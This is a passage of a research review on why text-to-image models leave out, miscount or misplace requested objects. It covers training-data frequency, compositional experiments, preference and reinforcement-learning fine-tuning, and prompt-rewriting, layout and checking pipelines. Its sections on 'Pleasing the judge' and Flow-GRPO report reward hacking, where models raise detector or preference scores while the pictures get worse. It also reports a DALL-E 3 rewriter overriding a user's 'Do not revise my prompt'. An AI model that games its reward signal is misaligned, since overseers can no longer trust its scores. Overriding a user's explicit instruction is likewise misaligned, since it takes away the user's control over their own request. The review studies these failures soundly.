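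$$\text{score} \approx a + b \log_{10} f,$$

where *f* is the number of examples. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 therefore brings about the same improvement as going from 100,000 to a million. Most concepts are at the low end, and more than two-thirds were extremely rare compared with the size of the datasets. Collecting another dataset from the web would not help much, because the same concepts tend to be rare in all of them.

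Udandarao and colleagues' main results for image generators use a score for how attractive the pictures are, which is a poor measure of omission. They report similar trends for CLIP similarity and human ratings. They also tested three Stable Diffusion models on prompts for some of the 290 rarest concepts, and the models often drew the wrong thing for "ocarina" (a small wind instrument) and "chuck-will's-widow" (a bird).

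This is a correlation, and rare things may also be harder to draw. It also doesn't explain why Stable Diffusion 2.1 so often left out an object when the prompt named two COCO objects, even though it almost always drew a single one. Each object may be common while the pair is rare, and no dataset can include every pair, let alone every pair in every colour and position. A model therefore has to draw combinations that were absent from its training data, an ability called compositional generalization. It is hard to check which combinations are absent from billions of web images, so researchers have studied this ability by building small datasets.

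### Learning the parts before the whole

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small diffusion models on pictures that each showed one shape. The shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which gives eight combinations. The models received three binary digits instead of a text prompt. The training set contained large red circles and the three combinations that differ from them in one property, and the test used the other four.

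The model learned the training combinations first. Around the 20th pass through the data, it began to draw combinations that differed from these in one property, such as a large blue triangle. The small blue triangle, which differed in two, appeared suddenly around the 40th pass. Before then, the model had learned the right shape and size but still drew the triangle in red, the most common colour in training.

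Okawa and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. If a model has probability *p* of learning each of *n* independent abilities at each step, the probability that it has learned all of them after *t* steps is

$$P = \big(1 - (1-p)^t\big)^n.$$

With *p* = 0.05, the chance of having learned a given ability is 64% after 20 steps and 95% after 60. The chance of having learned all three is 26% after 20 steps and 87% after 60. The combined ability therefore lags and then catches up quickly. Some of the sudden rise comes from the scoring, which gives a small red triangle no credit for its correct shape and size. An average over the three properties rose much more smoothly.

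The number of examples mattered too. The model learned to change colours after seeing only about ten large blue circles, but it needed more large red triangles to learn to change shapes. It also needed more examples to generate unseen combinations than to generate those in the training data.

Poorly chosen training images could prevent the model from separating two properties. In one test, the only small shapes in training were triangles, and the model drew a small triangle when asked for a small circle. Fine-tuning the model on data with small circles added did not solve this, and the model forgot other things it had learned.

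The researchers repeated the main experiment with photographs of faces that varied in gender, hair colour and smile. The order of learning was broadly the same, with one exception that they attribute to the larger number of women in the data. But each picture in these experiments shows only one object or face, so no object could crowd out another.

### Several objects in a controlled world

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, extended this approach to scenes with up to ten objects. Their dataset, MOSAIC, consists of computer-rendered scenes for three tasks:

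- **Colour binding:** a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours.
- **Relations:** a second sphere in one of ten directions from a brown one.
- **Counting:** one to ten identical spheres.

They trained a U-Net and a transformer, each with about 90 million parameters, on datasets of 2,000 to 100,000 images. In some datasets, every colour pair, direction or count was equally common. In others, the most common was 7.5 times as frequent as the rarest, a pattern modelled on number words in web captions. They checked the generated images with separate classifiers that were almost perfect on test images.

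When the scene held only two objects, accuracy on colour binding and relations stayed above 90% for both designs at every dataset size, even with the unbalanced data. Counting accuracy was nearly perfect with 2,000 images, collapsed with 10,000 and 50,000, and recovered with 100,000. The balance of the data made little difference to counting. The success with 2,000 images came from memorization, since almost every output was a near copy of a training picture. With 10,000, the U-Net could no longer memorize the pictures but had not yet learned a general rule. Models with 40 and 200 million parameters showed the same dip.

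The errors were mostly omissions. At its best point with 10,000 images, after about 2,000 training steps, the U-Net drew one sphere correctly every time but ten spheres only 44% of the time. By step 20,000 it drew too few spheres much more often, although the pictures still looked sharp and the training loss had kept falling. This is direct evidence, on a small scale, that a diffusion model can get better at its training objective while getting worse at including everything.

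Part of the difficulty comes from the number of objects in the scene. When Jeong and colleagues added more objects to the colour and relation tasks, accuracy with 10,000 images also fell, though less than it did for counting. When they restricted the spheres to fixed sectors of the picture, counting improved greatly. Fixed sectors also helped in a more realistic version with cars on textured backgrounds, a larger model and text prompts. With 10,000 images, accuracy was 70% for cars in random places and 99% for cars in fixed sectors.

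### Combinations left out of training

In the second part of the study, Jeong and colleagues arranged the combinations in 10 × 10 grids, such as ten colours against ten counts, and withheld up to 80% of them from training. The model still saw every colour and every count, but it might never have seen a particular pairing, such as seven blue spheres.

Accuracy on the withheld combinations fell as the researchers withheld more. Colour binding held up best, followed by counting and then relations. More images helped but did not remove the decline, and longer training did not help. With half the combinations withheld, mistakes in colour and counting were usually near misses, such as red for purple or six spheres for seven. Mistakes in relations had no clear pattern, so the model seems not to have learned direction as separate from colour.

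Another experiment used pairs of more realistic objects, such as a dog and a bicycle, with varied camera distances and some objects partly hidden. The model did well on pairs it had seen together in training. On withheld pairs, it often drew only one of the two objects or replaced the second with something else. In this experiment, missing combinations in the training data directly caused the model to leave out objects.

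### Failures without a text encoder

The main MOSAIC models had no text encoder. They received each colour, direction or count as a one-hot label, a row of ten numbers that are all 0 except for a single 1, whose position gives the value. These labels have no word order to misread, and the label for "red" does not overlap with the label for "blue". The models still left out spheres and failed on new combinations, so text encoders cannot be the only cause of these failures.

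Jeong and colleagues trained a small network, together with the denoiser, to convert the labels into vectors. With 10,000 images, its vectors for different counts became hard to tell apart. They therefore replaced it with a frozen network already trained to keep the counts distinct, but counting still collapsed. When they used CLIP and ordinary text prompts instead, the transformer did slightly better at counting with 10,000 images and noticeably better on withheld combinations, but accuracy still fell as they withheld more combinations. The vectors therefore matter somewhat, as they do in Stable Diffusion, but much of the problem remains even when they are good.

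### From small scenes to large models

Results from a model trained on 100,000 pictures of coloured spheres may not apply to one trained on billions of photographs. Okawa and colleagues compare their experiments to research on mice, which can suggest ideas about people but can't settle medical questions.

Jeong and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on about 1,500 captioned images of counted objects and spatial relations. The training loss fell for both tasks. Accuracy on relations improved but accuracy on counting got worse at every setting they tried. The result matches MOSAIC, but 1,500 images is very few, and they measured accuracy with GenEval's detector, which has its own problems with counting. The experiment shows that a little fine-tuning can harm counting in a large model, but not why the original model counts badly.

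The finding that unbalanced data hardly matters is also limited in scope, because even the rarest count in the unbalanced set of 100,000 images had 3,000 images, whereas many concepts on the web have almost none. In captions from LAION-2B, a dataset of about two billion images, Jeong and colleagues found "in front of" more than ten times as often as "left of" or "right of". They also found that Stable Diffusion 3 draws a number more reliably if it is common in those captions. But small numbers are both more common and easier to draw, so this correlation doesn't show whether the model draws them better because they are common or because they are easy.

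GenEval 2 combines objects, colours and numbers mostly at random, so its human ratings provide a rough check. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Qwen-Image almost never left out a requested object, so they handle unusual combinations of objects far better than the small models handled withheld pairs. But they did worse on attributes and worst on counts and positions, close to the order of difficulty in MOSAIC. The small experiments are therefore probably a better guide to why current models miscount and misplace objects than to how often they leave one out.

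## Training models to follow prompts with rewards and preferences

The MOSAIC experiments showed that the ordinary training loss can keep falling while a model draws fewer and fewer of the requested spheres. Many developers therefore add a second stage of training, in which the model learns from judgments of pictures. Preference optimization uses pairs of images and makes the model more likely to generate the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several images per prompt, a judge scores them, and training shifts the model towards those with higher scores. Both methods change the model's weights, so generating a picture takes no longer than before.

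### Learning from pairs

Diffusion DPO, the preference method in the AnchorSteer comparison, starts with two copies of a model. One stays frozen as a reference and the other learns. The method adds noise to a preferred image *w* and a rejected image *l* and checks how well each copy predicts the noise. If $D_w$ is the learning copy's squared error on the preferred image minus the reference's, and $D_l$ is the same difference for the rejected image, the loss is

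$$-\log \sigma\big(-k\,(D_w - D_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and *k* sets the strength. The loss falls when the learning copy gets better at the preferred image or worse at the rejected one. It also falls if both get worse but the rejected image does so faster, so a falling loss doesn't guarantee a better model.

People may prefer a picture for reasons unrelated to the prompt. In *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) therefore built pairs of pictures that differ mainly in one detail. FLUX.1-dev generated a picture, a vision-language model described it and proposed a change, such as a new colour for the ball, and an editing model made the change. The dataset has 57,474 original pictures and 94,502 edited ones.

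The BiDPO method uses pairs of pictures, each with its own caption. It shows the model one picture with both captions and trains it to prefer the right one, then does the same with the other picture. It gives errors inside the edited region twice the weight of errors elsewhere, except for object counts and positions, which depend on the whole picture. Training Stable Diffusion XL took 13 hours on four H100 processors.

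| Test | Stable Diffusion XL | With BiDPO |
|---|---|---|
| T2I-CompBench, colour | 58.9 | 79.4 |
| T2I-CompBench, shape | 46.9 | 60.5 |
| T2I-CompBench, spatial relations | 21.2 | 23.4 |
| GenEval, overall | 53 | 62 |
| GenEval, two objects | 68 | 86 |
| GenEval, two objects each in its own colour | 19 | 22 |
| GenEval 2, Soft-TIFA arithmetic mean | 50.1 | 56.7 |
| GenEval 2, Soft-TIFA geometric mean | 9.1 | 10.9 |

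The higher score for two objects suggests that the model leaves out fewer of them. The colour results are harder to interpret because the score rose by 20 points on T2I-CompBench but by only three on GenEval's test of two coloured objects. Some of the training captions came from T2I-CompBench. The paper's main text says they came from the test set, but its appendix says they came from the training set. If the main text is right, the T2I-CompBench gains are inflated.

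Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did not help. Preference training on images alone raised the two-object score to 78 but lowered the counting score from 42 to 15, and training on captions alone ruined the model.

Liu, Peng and colleagues also report large gains on GenEval 2 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, such as a rise from 8.0 to 27.6 on six-atom prompts, but they seem to be comparing two kinds of score. The baseline figures average 14.0, exactly the human score that Kamath and colleagues reported for that model. The figures for the BiDPO version average 21.6 and look like Soft-TIFA scores. The original model already scored 21.3 on Soft-TIFA, so BiDPO may have brought almost no gain.

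### Learning from scored groups

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, applied reinforcement learning to flow-matching models. For each prompt, the model generates a group of *G* images (24 in their experiments), and a judge gives image *i* a reward $R_i$. The image's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Suppose the model draws the cube and the sphere four times and the judge gives scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes pictures like the first and fourth more likely and pictures like the other two less likely. If only the first picture had succeeded, its advantage would be +1.73 and the others would each get −0.58, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all four had failed, every score would equal the mean, so the group would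 provide no training signal.

Flow-GRPO has to calculate how likely an image was in order to make it more likely. The usual sampler has no randomness after the starting noise, so Flow-GRPO adds fresh noise at every step. It also adjusts the velocity so that, in theory, the overall distribution of images stays the same. Each step is then a random draw with a known probability, which training can raise or lower. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence keeps the model close to the original. Flow-GRPO generates the training images in 10 steps instead of 40, which made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward.

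The reward for prompt-following came from GenEval's own detector, with partial credit. If the prompt asked for four spheres, an image with three would earn 0.75. The table shows GenEval scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

| Task | Before | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 78 | 99 |
| Counting | 50 | 95 |
| Colours | 81 | 92 |
| Position | 24 | 99 |
| Two objects each in its own colour | 52 | 86 |
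| Overall | 63 | 95 |

The model also improved on prompts unlike those it was trained on. When Liu, Liu and colleagues trained it on 60 kinds of object and tested it on 20 others, its overall score rose from 64 to 90. Training on groups of two to four objects raised its accuracy on groups of five or six from 13% to 48%. On T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of T2I-CompBench, its score for left–right and above–below relations rose from 28.5 to 54.5, though its texture score fell by a point.

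But the training prompts came from the same scripts as GenEval's test prompts, with duplicates removed, and the same program scored the images in both training and testing. That program often marks good pictures from newer models as wrong, so a model that scores 95 on GenEval has probably learned, in part, to draw objects in ways the program's detector recognises.

### Pleasing the judge

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes what is usually called reward hacking, in which a model's scores rise but people find its pictures worse. A judge that rejects good pictures can also cause harm. When Mun and colleagues audited EPIC's pictures, GPT-5.5 overruled GenEval on 29 of the 41 colour prompts that GenEval had marked as failures. If four pictures are all correct but the detector misses the object in one, that picture gets an advantage of −1.73, and training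 pushes the model away from a correct picture.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of Janus-Pro-1B with different rewards. Janus-Pro is autoregressive, so the details may differ for diffusion models. When the reward came from an object detector, the detector's scores rose but measures of image quality and human preference fell, and the pictures became simpler, less varied and centred on the objects. When it came from HPS, a model of human preference, the colours became garish and the pictures matched their prompts less well. Combining the two rewards helped only partly. Every version produced deformities, such as extra limbs or a human body with a bear's head.

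The judges were poor at detecting such faults. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 of 202 pairs that each contained one picture with deformities and one without. Hong, Kao and colleagues therefore added a second judge, ArtifactReward, a vision-language model with instructions tuned on about 200 example pictures. It scored the picture without deformities higher in 161 pairs. When they trained with both the detector and ArtifactReward, realism on the WISE benchmark rose from 0.41 to 0.56 and consistency with the prompt from 0.29 to 0.32.

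Flow-GRPO guards against reward hacking mainly with a KL penalty. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 95 on GenEval with or without the penalty, but its score on DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. When Liu, Liu and colleagues used a human-preference model as the reward, image quality held up without the penalty, but different seeds gave nearly identical pictures. The penalty prevented this but made training take longer. They still saw occasional reward hacking on some prompts.

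### From GenEval to GenEval 2

A model that has learned to follow prompts in general should keep its gains on a harder test with a different judge. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, used GenEval 2 to test versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that had been trained on GenEval-style prompts. They generated 128 images per prompt and calculated the expected Soft-TIFA score (geometric mean) for a single image, the best of 8, and the best of 128.

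| Model | GenEval | GenEval 2, one image | Best of 8 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 63 | 18.0 | 41.9 | 68.5 |
| with Flow-GRPO | 95 | 23.5 | 44.1 | 66.6 |
| with GRPO-Guard | 95 | 24.0 | 42.8 | 64.4 |
| with QUPO | 88 | 22.9 | 46.2 | 70.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, no guidance | 23 | 10.0 | 32.2 | 60.6 |
| with DiffusionNFT, no guidance | 95 | 18.3 | 35.8 | 56.1 |

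Flow-GRPO gains 32 points on GenEval but only 5.5 on GenEval 2. The tests use different scales, so the two gains are not directly comparable, but a model with near-perfect GenEval results still does badly on GenEval 2. Without guidance, DiffusionNFT, another reinforcement learning method, roughly matches the original model with guidance. This halves the number of network runs but does not improve prompt-following.

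These scores are all automatic, and human ratings would probably be lower. In the study by Kamath and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had a similar Soft-TIFA score, 22.8, but people judged only 14.3% of its images fully correct. The gap may be different for a model trained with reinforcement learning.

With 128 attempts, the original model beats every trained version except QUPO. Wang and Ying explain this by ranking each model's images for a prompt from worst to best. If $\Delta Q(u)$ is the trained model's average lead at rank *u*, where 0 is the worst image and 1 the best, its lead with the best of *N* images is

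$$\int_0^1 \Delta Q(u)\; N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

A model's average score for a single image gives equal weight to images of every rank, while its average score for the best of 128 gives half the weight to the top 0.5%. Training can therefore improve typical images and still lose the rare ones that get a hard prompt right. If training lowered the success rate on a difficult prompt from 2% to 0.5%, the single-image score would hardly change, but the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts would fall from 92% to 47%. Consistent with this, training made little difference to single-image scores on prompts with nine or ten atoms, but all four reinforcement learning methods in the study scored below the original model on the best of 128 images.

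The proposed remedy, QUPO, rewards an image according to how much it would raise the expected best score in groups of several sizes. It scores higher than the original model throughout the table. It also kept BAGEL's best-of-64 score roughly unchanged (71.7 before training, 71.8 after), while a standard method lowered it to 68.9. However, QUPO's gain on GenEval was smaller. In the main results, the same judge picks and scores the best image, so some of the chosen images may be ones it mistakenly scores highly.

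The loss at large *N* does not always occur. For lettering, the trained models' lead shrank with more attempts but stayed positive, and for human-preference scores the lead hardly changed.

### Learning from a correction

A reward of 0 doesn't show what went wrong in a picture, but a vision-language model can identify the error and write a more explicit prompt. The image model can then learn to respond to the user's prompt as it would to the new one. Li, Chen and colleagues found that this trains the model on the wrong changes. When a picture for "four brown monkeys" showed three, the new prompt restored the fourth but also put the monkeys on a mossy log at sunset, and most of the training signal came from the added scenery.

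Their method, Hindsight Twins, has the critic write its new prompt with a gap where the error was. Filling the gap with "four" gives the corrected prompt *r*, and filling it with "three" gives its twin $\tilde r$, which describes the failed picture. The method adds noise to that picture and trains the model, given the user's prompt *c*, to predict

$$v^\star = v(c) + 2\lambda t\,\big[v(r) - v(\tilde r)\big].$$

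Here *v* is the velocity predicted by a copy of the model from the start of the training round, *t* is the noise level and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The log and the sunset appear in both prompts, so their effects mostly cancel, leaving the difference between four monkeys and three. The factor *t* gives more weight to high noise levels, at which the layout forms. Changing a word would also change the text encoder's vectors for neighbouring words, so the method copies the vectors for the shared words from one prompt to the other.

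Li, Chen and colleagues trained three models on half of GenEval 2's prompts and tested them on the other half. The second judge in the table comes from a different model family than the critic.

| Model | GenEval 2, Soft-TIFA | GenEval 2, second judge | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 → 45.3 | 50.4 → 59.2 | 73.9 → 77.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 19.6 → 30.7 | 35.4 → 47.9 | 67.3 → 74.1 |
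| FLUX.2-klein (4B) | 23.5 → 25.4 | 40.9 → 43.9 | 76.4 → 77.5 |

The training and test prompts share templates, which may explain part of the gain. But when Qwen-Image-2512 was trained on 800 separately written prompts, its score on the full benchmark rose even more, from 31.8 to 49.0. On OneIG-Bench, whose prompts describe richer scenes, the three models gained only one to three points. A second judge agreed with the first, which makes it less likely that the models simply learned to exploit the first, but both judges are vision-language models and could make the same mistakes.

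A correction also seems to contain more information than a score. DiffusionNFT lowered Qwen-Image-2512's score to 27.4 with one image per prompt. With four images per prompt, the score reached 38.0, still 11 points below Hindsight Twins.

To test whether the critic's biases carry over into the images, the researchers told it to put warm sunset light in every new prompt. After training directly on those prompts, or on a cruder contrast between prompts, the models drew sunsets in 82% to 99.6% of test images. With Hindsight Twins the rate was 1.2% to 2.4%, about the same as before training. Soft-TIFA doesn't penalise unrequested sunsets, so the benchmark score alone would not have revealed the problem. Random mistakes by the critic did less harm. When the researchers replaced half of its valid critiques with ones meant for other images, the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fell only from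 30.9 to 28.4.

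## Rewriting the prompt, planning the layout and checking the result

Hindsight Twins uses a language model's corrections only during training. Many other systems leave the image model unchanged and use a language model each time they generate a picture. The language model may rewrite the prompt, plan where each object goes, or check the result and specify corrections. Some of these methods need only text and finished images, so they also work with closed models, but they require extra computation for every picture.

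### Rewriting the prompt

A rewriter expands the user's prompt before it reaches the image model. For the cube and the sphere, it might add that the cube is on the left of the table and the sphere on the right, with a clear gap between them. This takes one call to a language model and suits image models trained on long captions, such as DALL-E 3.

*GenOlympiad*, the benchmark of prompts chosen for their difficulty, compared two rewriters on GPT-Image-2.5: GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose language model, and PromptEnhancer-32B, a specialized rewriter. The table gives strict scores, the percentage of images that met every hard requirement.

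| Ability | Original prompt | PromptEnhancer-32B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent computation | 6.5 | 15.2 | 55.8 |
| Text fidelity | 30.4 | 26.9 | 62.2 |
| Long-range consistency | 9.8 | 11.0 | 27.2 |
| Physical consistency | 8.1 | 8.3 | 25.0 |
| Quantity and precision | 13.2 | 16.7 | 24.3 |
| World knowledge | 6.8 | 6.8 | 17.8 |
| Counterfactual instructions | 23.0 | 21.3 | 33.0 |
| Symbolic systems | 20.5 | 19.8 | 30.4 |
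| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| Overall | 14.9 | 15.1 | 33.0 |

Rewriting prompts with GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled the overall score, while PromptEnhancer-32B added almost nothing. The gain was largest for prompts that require some reasoning. A request for 23 dice that add up to 131 requires the image model to do the arithmetic, but a rewriter can do it first and specify sixteen sixes and seven fives.

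The paper's text calls the gain in spatial reasoning very limited, but its table shows that the score fell with both rewriters. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the relaxed score, which gives partial credit, hardly changed (34.6 before rewriting and 34.3 after). The fall may be partly chance, because each ability has only about 90 prompts and both rewriters were compared with the same run without rewriting. Still, these results give no evidence that a better description makes the image model better at perspective.

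Rewriting helps less on GenEval 2, whose prompts state directly what should appear. *Look Back to Move Forward* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rewriter raised Qwen-Image-2512's overall score from 29.0 to 39.8. The score for attributes rose from 65.2 to 81.1 and the score for positions from 58.1 to 73.8, but the score for counts fell from 66.9 to 64.0. Promptist, an older rewriter, lowered the overall score to 27.4.

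Rewriting can also cause omissions. In *Graph2Scene* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026), a small vision-language model reorganised long prompts into structured descriptions for FLUX.1. The share of requested objects that appeared in the images fell from 75% to 69%, and the share of correct relations fell from 42% to 35%. Structured text had improved Qwen-Image's results, but that model was trained on captions with the same structure.

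If the rewriter drops the sphere, even a perfect image model will leave it out. The rewriter may also add things the user didn't ask for. In *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who found a DALL-E 3 picture beautiful but too elaborate added "Do not revise my prompt", but the system revised it anyway. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* confirms that customers of its Azure service could not turn off DALL-E 3's rewriter, and that the same prompt could produce different rewrites. For the later GPT-4o image generator, the Prompt Engineering Guide's *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide* warns that ChatGPT sometimes changed prompts with several components, especially long ones.

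Developers can at least check for this. OpenAI's *Image generation* explains that when a language model calls the image generator as a tool, it automatically revises the prompt and returns the new text in a field called `revised_prompt`. If the sphere is missing from that text, the language model left it out, not the image model. Developers can also call OpenAI's image models without going through a language model.

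### Planning the layout

A rewritten prompt can specify that the sphere belongs on the right, but the image model may still put it elsewhere or leave it out. Layout methods reserve a region of the picture for each object. GLIGEN, from 2023, added new attention layers to a diffusion model and trained them to accept boxes as input. LLM-grounded diffusion, from the same year, had a language model propose the boxes, so the user did not have to draw them.

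Graph2Scene, from November 2026, plans relations as well as places, and works on FLUX.1 without any training:

1. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B turns the prompt into a scene graph. Each object gets a description and a box, and each relation connects two objects.
2. FLUX.1 generates a trial image without any control. Graph2Scene uses its attention maps to estimate how much help the prompt needs.
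3. FLUX.1 generates the final image with attention masks. The words "blue sphere" and the patches in the sphere's box can read each other, and "on" connects only to the boxes of the objects it relates. Patches in different boxes can read each other only if a relation links their objects.
4. The masks control mainly the layout at first and shift gradually towards the relations. Then they switch off, and FLUX.1 finishes the image normally.

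The trial image determines how long the control lasts:

$$T_{\text{control}} = \max(L_{\max}, O_{\max}) \cdot T_c.$$

$L_{\max}$ is the largest leakage, the share of a word's strong attention that falls outside its main region. $O_{\max}$ is the largest overlap between the regions of two objects or two relations. $T_c$ is 60% of the denoising steps. If the regions for "cube" and "sphere" overlap by half and no word's leakage exceeds one half, the control lasts for 30% of the steps.

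One example shows why relations need their own masks. When the prompt included a girl giving a balloon to a boy, the image generated without control left out the boy. With boxes alone, all three appeared, but the attention for "gives" fell mainly on the hand of an unrelated man. When the mask linked "gives" to the girl, the boy and the balloon, the handover became much clearer.

Li and colleagues tested each part on prompts that combined 8 to 20 concepts. The table shows the percentage of each kind of requirement that the images met.

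| Method | Objects present | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 75 | 31 | 42 |
| Rewritten prompt only | 69 | 32 | 35 |
| Layout control only | 80 | 64 | 59 |
| Relation control only | 60 | 7 | 27 |
| Graph2Scene | 88 | 74 | 84 |

Layout control doubles the score for attributes, and relation control helps only when there is a layout. Graph2Scene also beat Regional Prompt, an earlier FLUX.1 method that gives each region its own prompt. Regional Prompt got 59% of relations right. But Qwen3-VL-8B both planned the layouts and judged the pictures, so the same misreading of a prompt could affect both the layout and the evaluation.

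Applying control for too many steps ruins the image, because FLUX.1 was trained with every patch attending to every other and the masks prevent that. Quality peaked with about 14 steps of control, and the images collapsed at 24 or more.

Graph2Scene took 87 to 126 seconds per image on an Nvidia L20 processor, compared with 64 to 83 for Regional Prompt. Planning alone took 28 to 56 seconds. The extra time is most worthwhile for long prompts. On prompts of 800 to 1,000 tokens, Graph2Scene got 53% of relations right, compared with 15% for Regional Prompt. On prompts of 200 to 400 tokens, the gap was only eight points, and Regional Prompt did better on attributes.

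### Checking and correcting

A plan can't correct an error in the finished picture, so other systems check each picture against a list of requirements and keep working until one passes or they reach a set limit.

EPIC, by Mun and colleagues, converts the prompt once into a fixed list of checks, such as whether there is a sphere and whether it is blue. It also prepares several rewrites of the prompt and generates an image from one of them. It then counts the objects with an object detector, checks their positions using bounding boxes and depth estimates, and checks most attributes with a network that compares image regions with text. It marks each check as satisfied, violated or uncertain.

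The next step depends on the error. If the sphere is present but red, an editing model can recolour it. If an object is in the wrong place, or edits keep failing, EPIC generates a new picture from another rewrite. It stops when every check passes. If that hasn't happened after 32 runs of the image models, it returns the best picture so far.

An edit that recolours the sphere may also remove the cube, and a system that always continues from the latest picture then has to repair the damage. GenRevisit, the system in *Look Back to Move Forward*, keeps all its pictures and can return to any of them. Its planner, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B, decides at each step whether to generate a new picture, edit an earlier one, look up written advice or submit the best picture. It can run the image models at most five times.

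The next table gives GenEval 2 scores (Soft-TIFA geometric means). RAISE and T2I-Copilot are earlier systems in which language models review the pictures and direct further attempts.

| Image model | System | Score | Image-model runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | None | 34.2 | 1 |
| | T2I-Copilot | 36.6 | 1.2 |
| | Best of 32 images | 41.6 | 32 |
| | RAISE | 52.2 | 19.8 |
| | EPIC | 71.5 | 13.6 |
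| Qwen-Image-2512 | None | 29.0 | 1 |
| | EPIC (240 prompts) | 69.4 | 13.4 |
| | GenRevisit | 84.3 | 2.6 |

EPIC does far better than choosing the best of 32 pictures and uses fewer than half as many runs. It makes 2.5 language-model calls per prompt, compared with 9.1 for RAISE, which revises its list of requirements as it goes. No single part of EPIC explains the gain. On FLUX.2-klein-9B, its score fell to 59.7 without rewrites, to 63.7 when a vision-language model replaced the specialized checking tools, and to 65.9 when a random policy chose the next step.

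EPIC's gain on ordinary prompts is much less certain. In an audit by GPT-5.6 Sol, 97.6% of the lists of checks were complete for GenEval 2 but only 73.5% for DrawBench, whose prompts don't follow templates. The other lists omitted a requirement or attached it to the wrong object. If the list leaves out the sphere, EPIC can accept a picture without it. The checks also passed only 61.8% of the requirements that GPT-5.6 Sol marked as satisfied, so EPIC often keeps working on something that is already right.

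People compared EPIC's DrawBench pictures with those of plain generation and the three rival systems in 2,400 paired ratings, which showed no significant difference in prompt-following or quality. On 600 natural-language prompts from another benchmark, EPIC met an average of 83.3% of the requirements, compared with 81.1% for plain generation, but this difference was not significant either.

GenRevisit depends heavily on its training. With an untrained planner, the system scored 49.7. Wang and colleagues first trained the planner to imitate GPT-5.5, using only actions that had worked, which raised the score to 81.5. Standard reinforcement learning then lowered it to 80.3, perhaps because it rewards every step of a successful attempt, even those that made the picture worse. The final version instead gives each step credit according to

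$$q = \frac{\max(0,\; U_{\text{new}} - U_{\text{old}})}{D - U_{\text{old}}},$$

where *U* is mainly the number of correct atoms and *D* is its highest possible value. If an edit raises a seven-atom picture from five correct atoms to six, it closes about half the remaining gap. A harmful edit gets no credit. This brought the score to 84.3.

Being able to return to earlier pictures also helps. The researchers took 200 cases that GPT-5.5 had not solved after three pictures and allowed it two more. The final score averaged 55.2 when GPT-5.5 could edit any picture, 52.4 when it had to edit the highest-scoring one, and 50.2 when it had to edit the latest.

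The score of 84.3 considerably overstates how well the system would work for users. GenRevisit's internal judge gives practically the same scores as GenEval 2's official one, so the system in effect gets the benchmark's score for every picture and submits the one that scores highest. Even without edits, choosing the best of eight images with the benchmark's own judge more than doubled Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score. Some of that improvement is real, but some may come from choosing pictures that the judge mistakenly scored too high. For a user's own prompt, a model would first have to write the list of atoms, and EPIC's results on DrawBench suggest that the list would often be incomplete.

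Some evidence suggests that the skill carries over, as the same planner raised Z-Image-Turbo's score from 31.0 to 74.4 without further training. With Qwen-Image-2512, verbs still scored only 53.9, while every other category scored at least 90. Soft-TIFA often marks correct verbs as wrong, which probably explains part of the low verb score.

### Reasoning before drawing in commercial products

Commercial products now include some of these steps. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 says its thinking mode turns a basic prompt into a "well-researched and thought-through final image". According to The Next Web, the model plans the composition and reasons about how elements relate in space before it draws. Thinking mode, which is available only to paying subscribers, can also check the output.

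The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* compares this with Nano Banana Pro. Google's *Image generation with Gemini* says that, by default, Nano Banana Pro refines an image's composition before generating it.

OpenAI's system card gives no figures for how much thinking improves prompt-following, and its announcement of Images 2.5 does not mention planning or checking. In *GenOlympiad*, having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts added 18 points to GPT-Image-2.5's score, which suggests that the image model was not already doing all the useful reasoning itself. This result is weak evidence about ChatGPT's thinking mode, which may do similar work before it calls the image model.

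OpenAI also trained thinking mode to turn disallowed requests into safe ones. On prompts designed to break OpenAI's rules, 6.7% of the images made with thinking broke them, compared with 22.0% of those made without it. An element missing from an image made by such a product may therefore have been left out deliberately.

### Drawing by writing code

A language model can also write a program that draws the picture, instead of using an image model. *GenOlympiad* had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a web page that draws the requested scene with JavaScript. GPT-6 Astra's strict score was 40.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 37.5, compared with 23.9 for Nano Banana Pro, the best image model. On quantity and precision, GPT-6 Astra scored 40.8 and Nano Banana Pro scored 17.1. A program can draw 35 objects by running a loop 35 times, without estimating how many fit.

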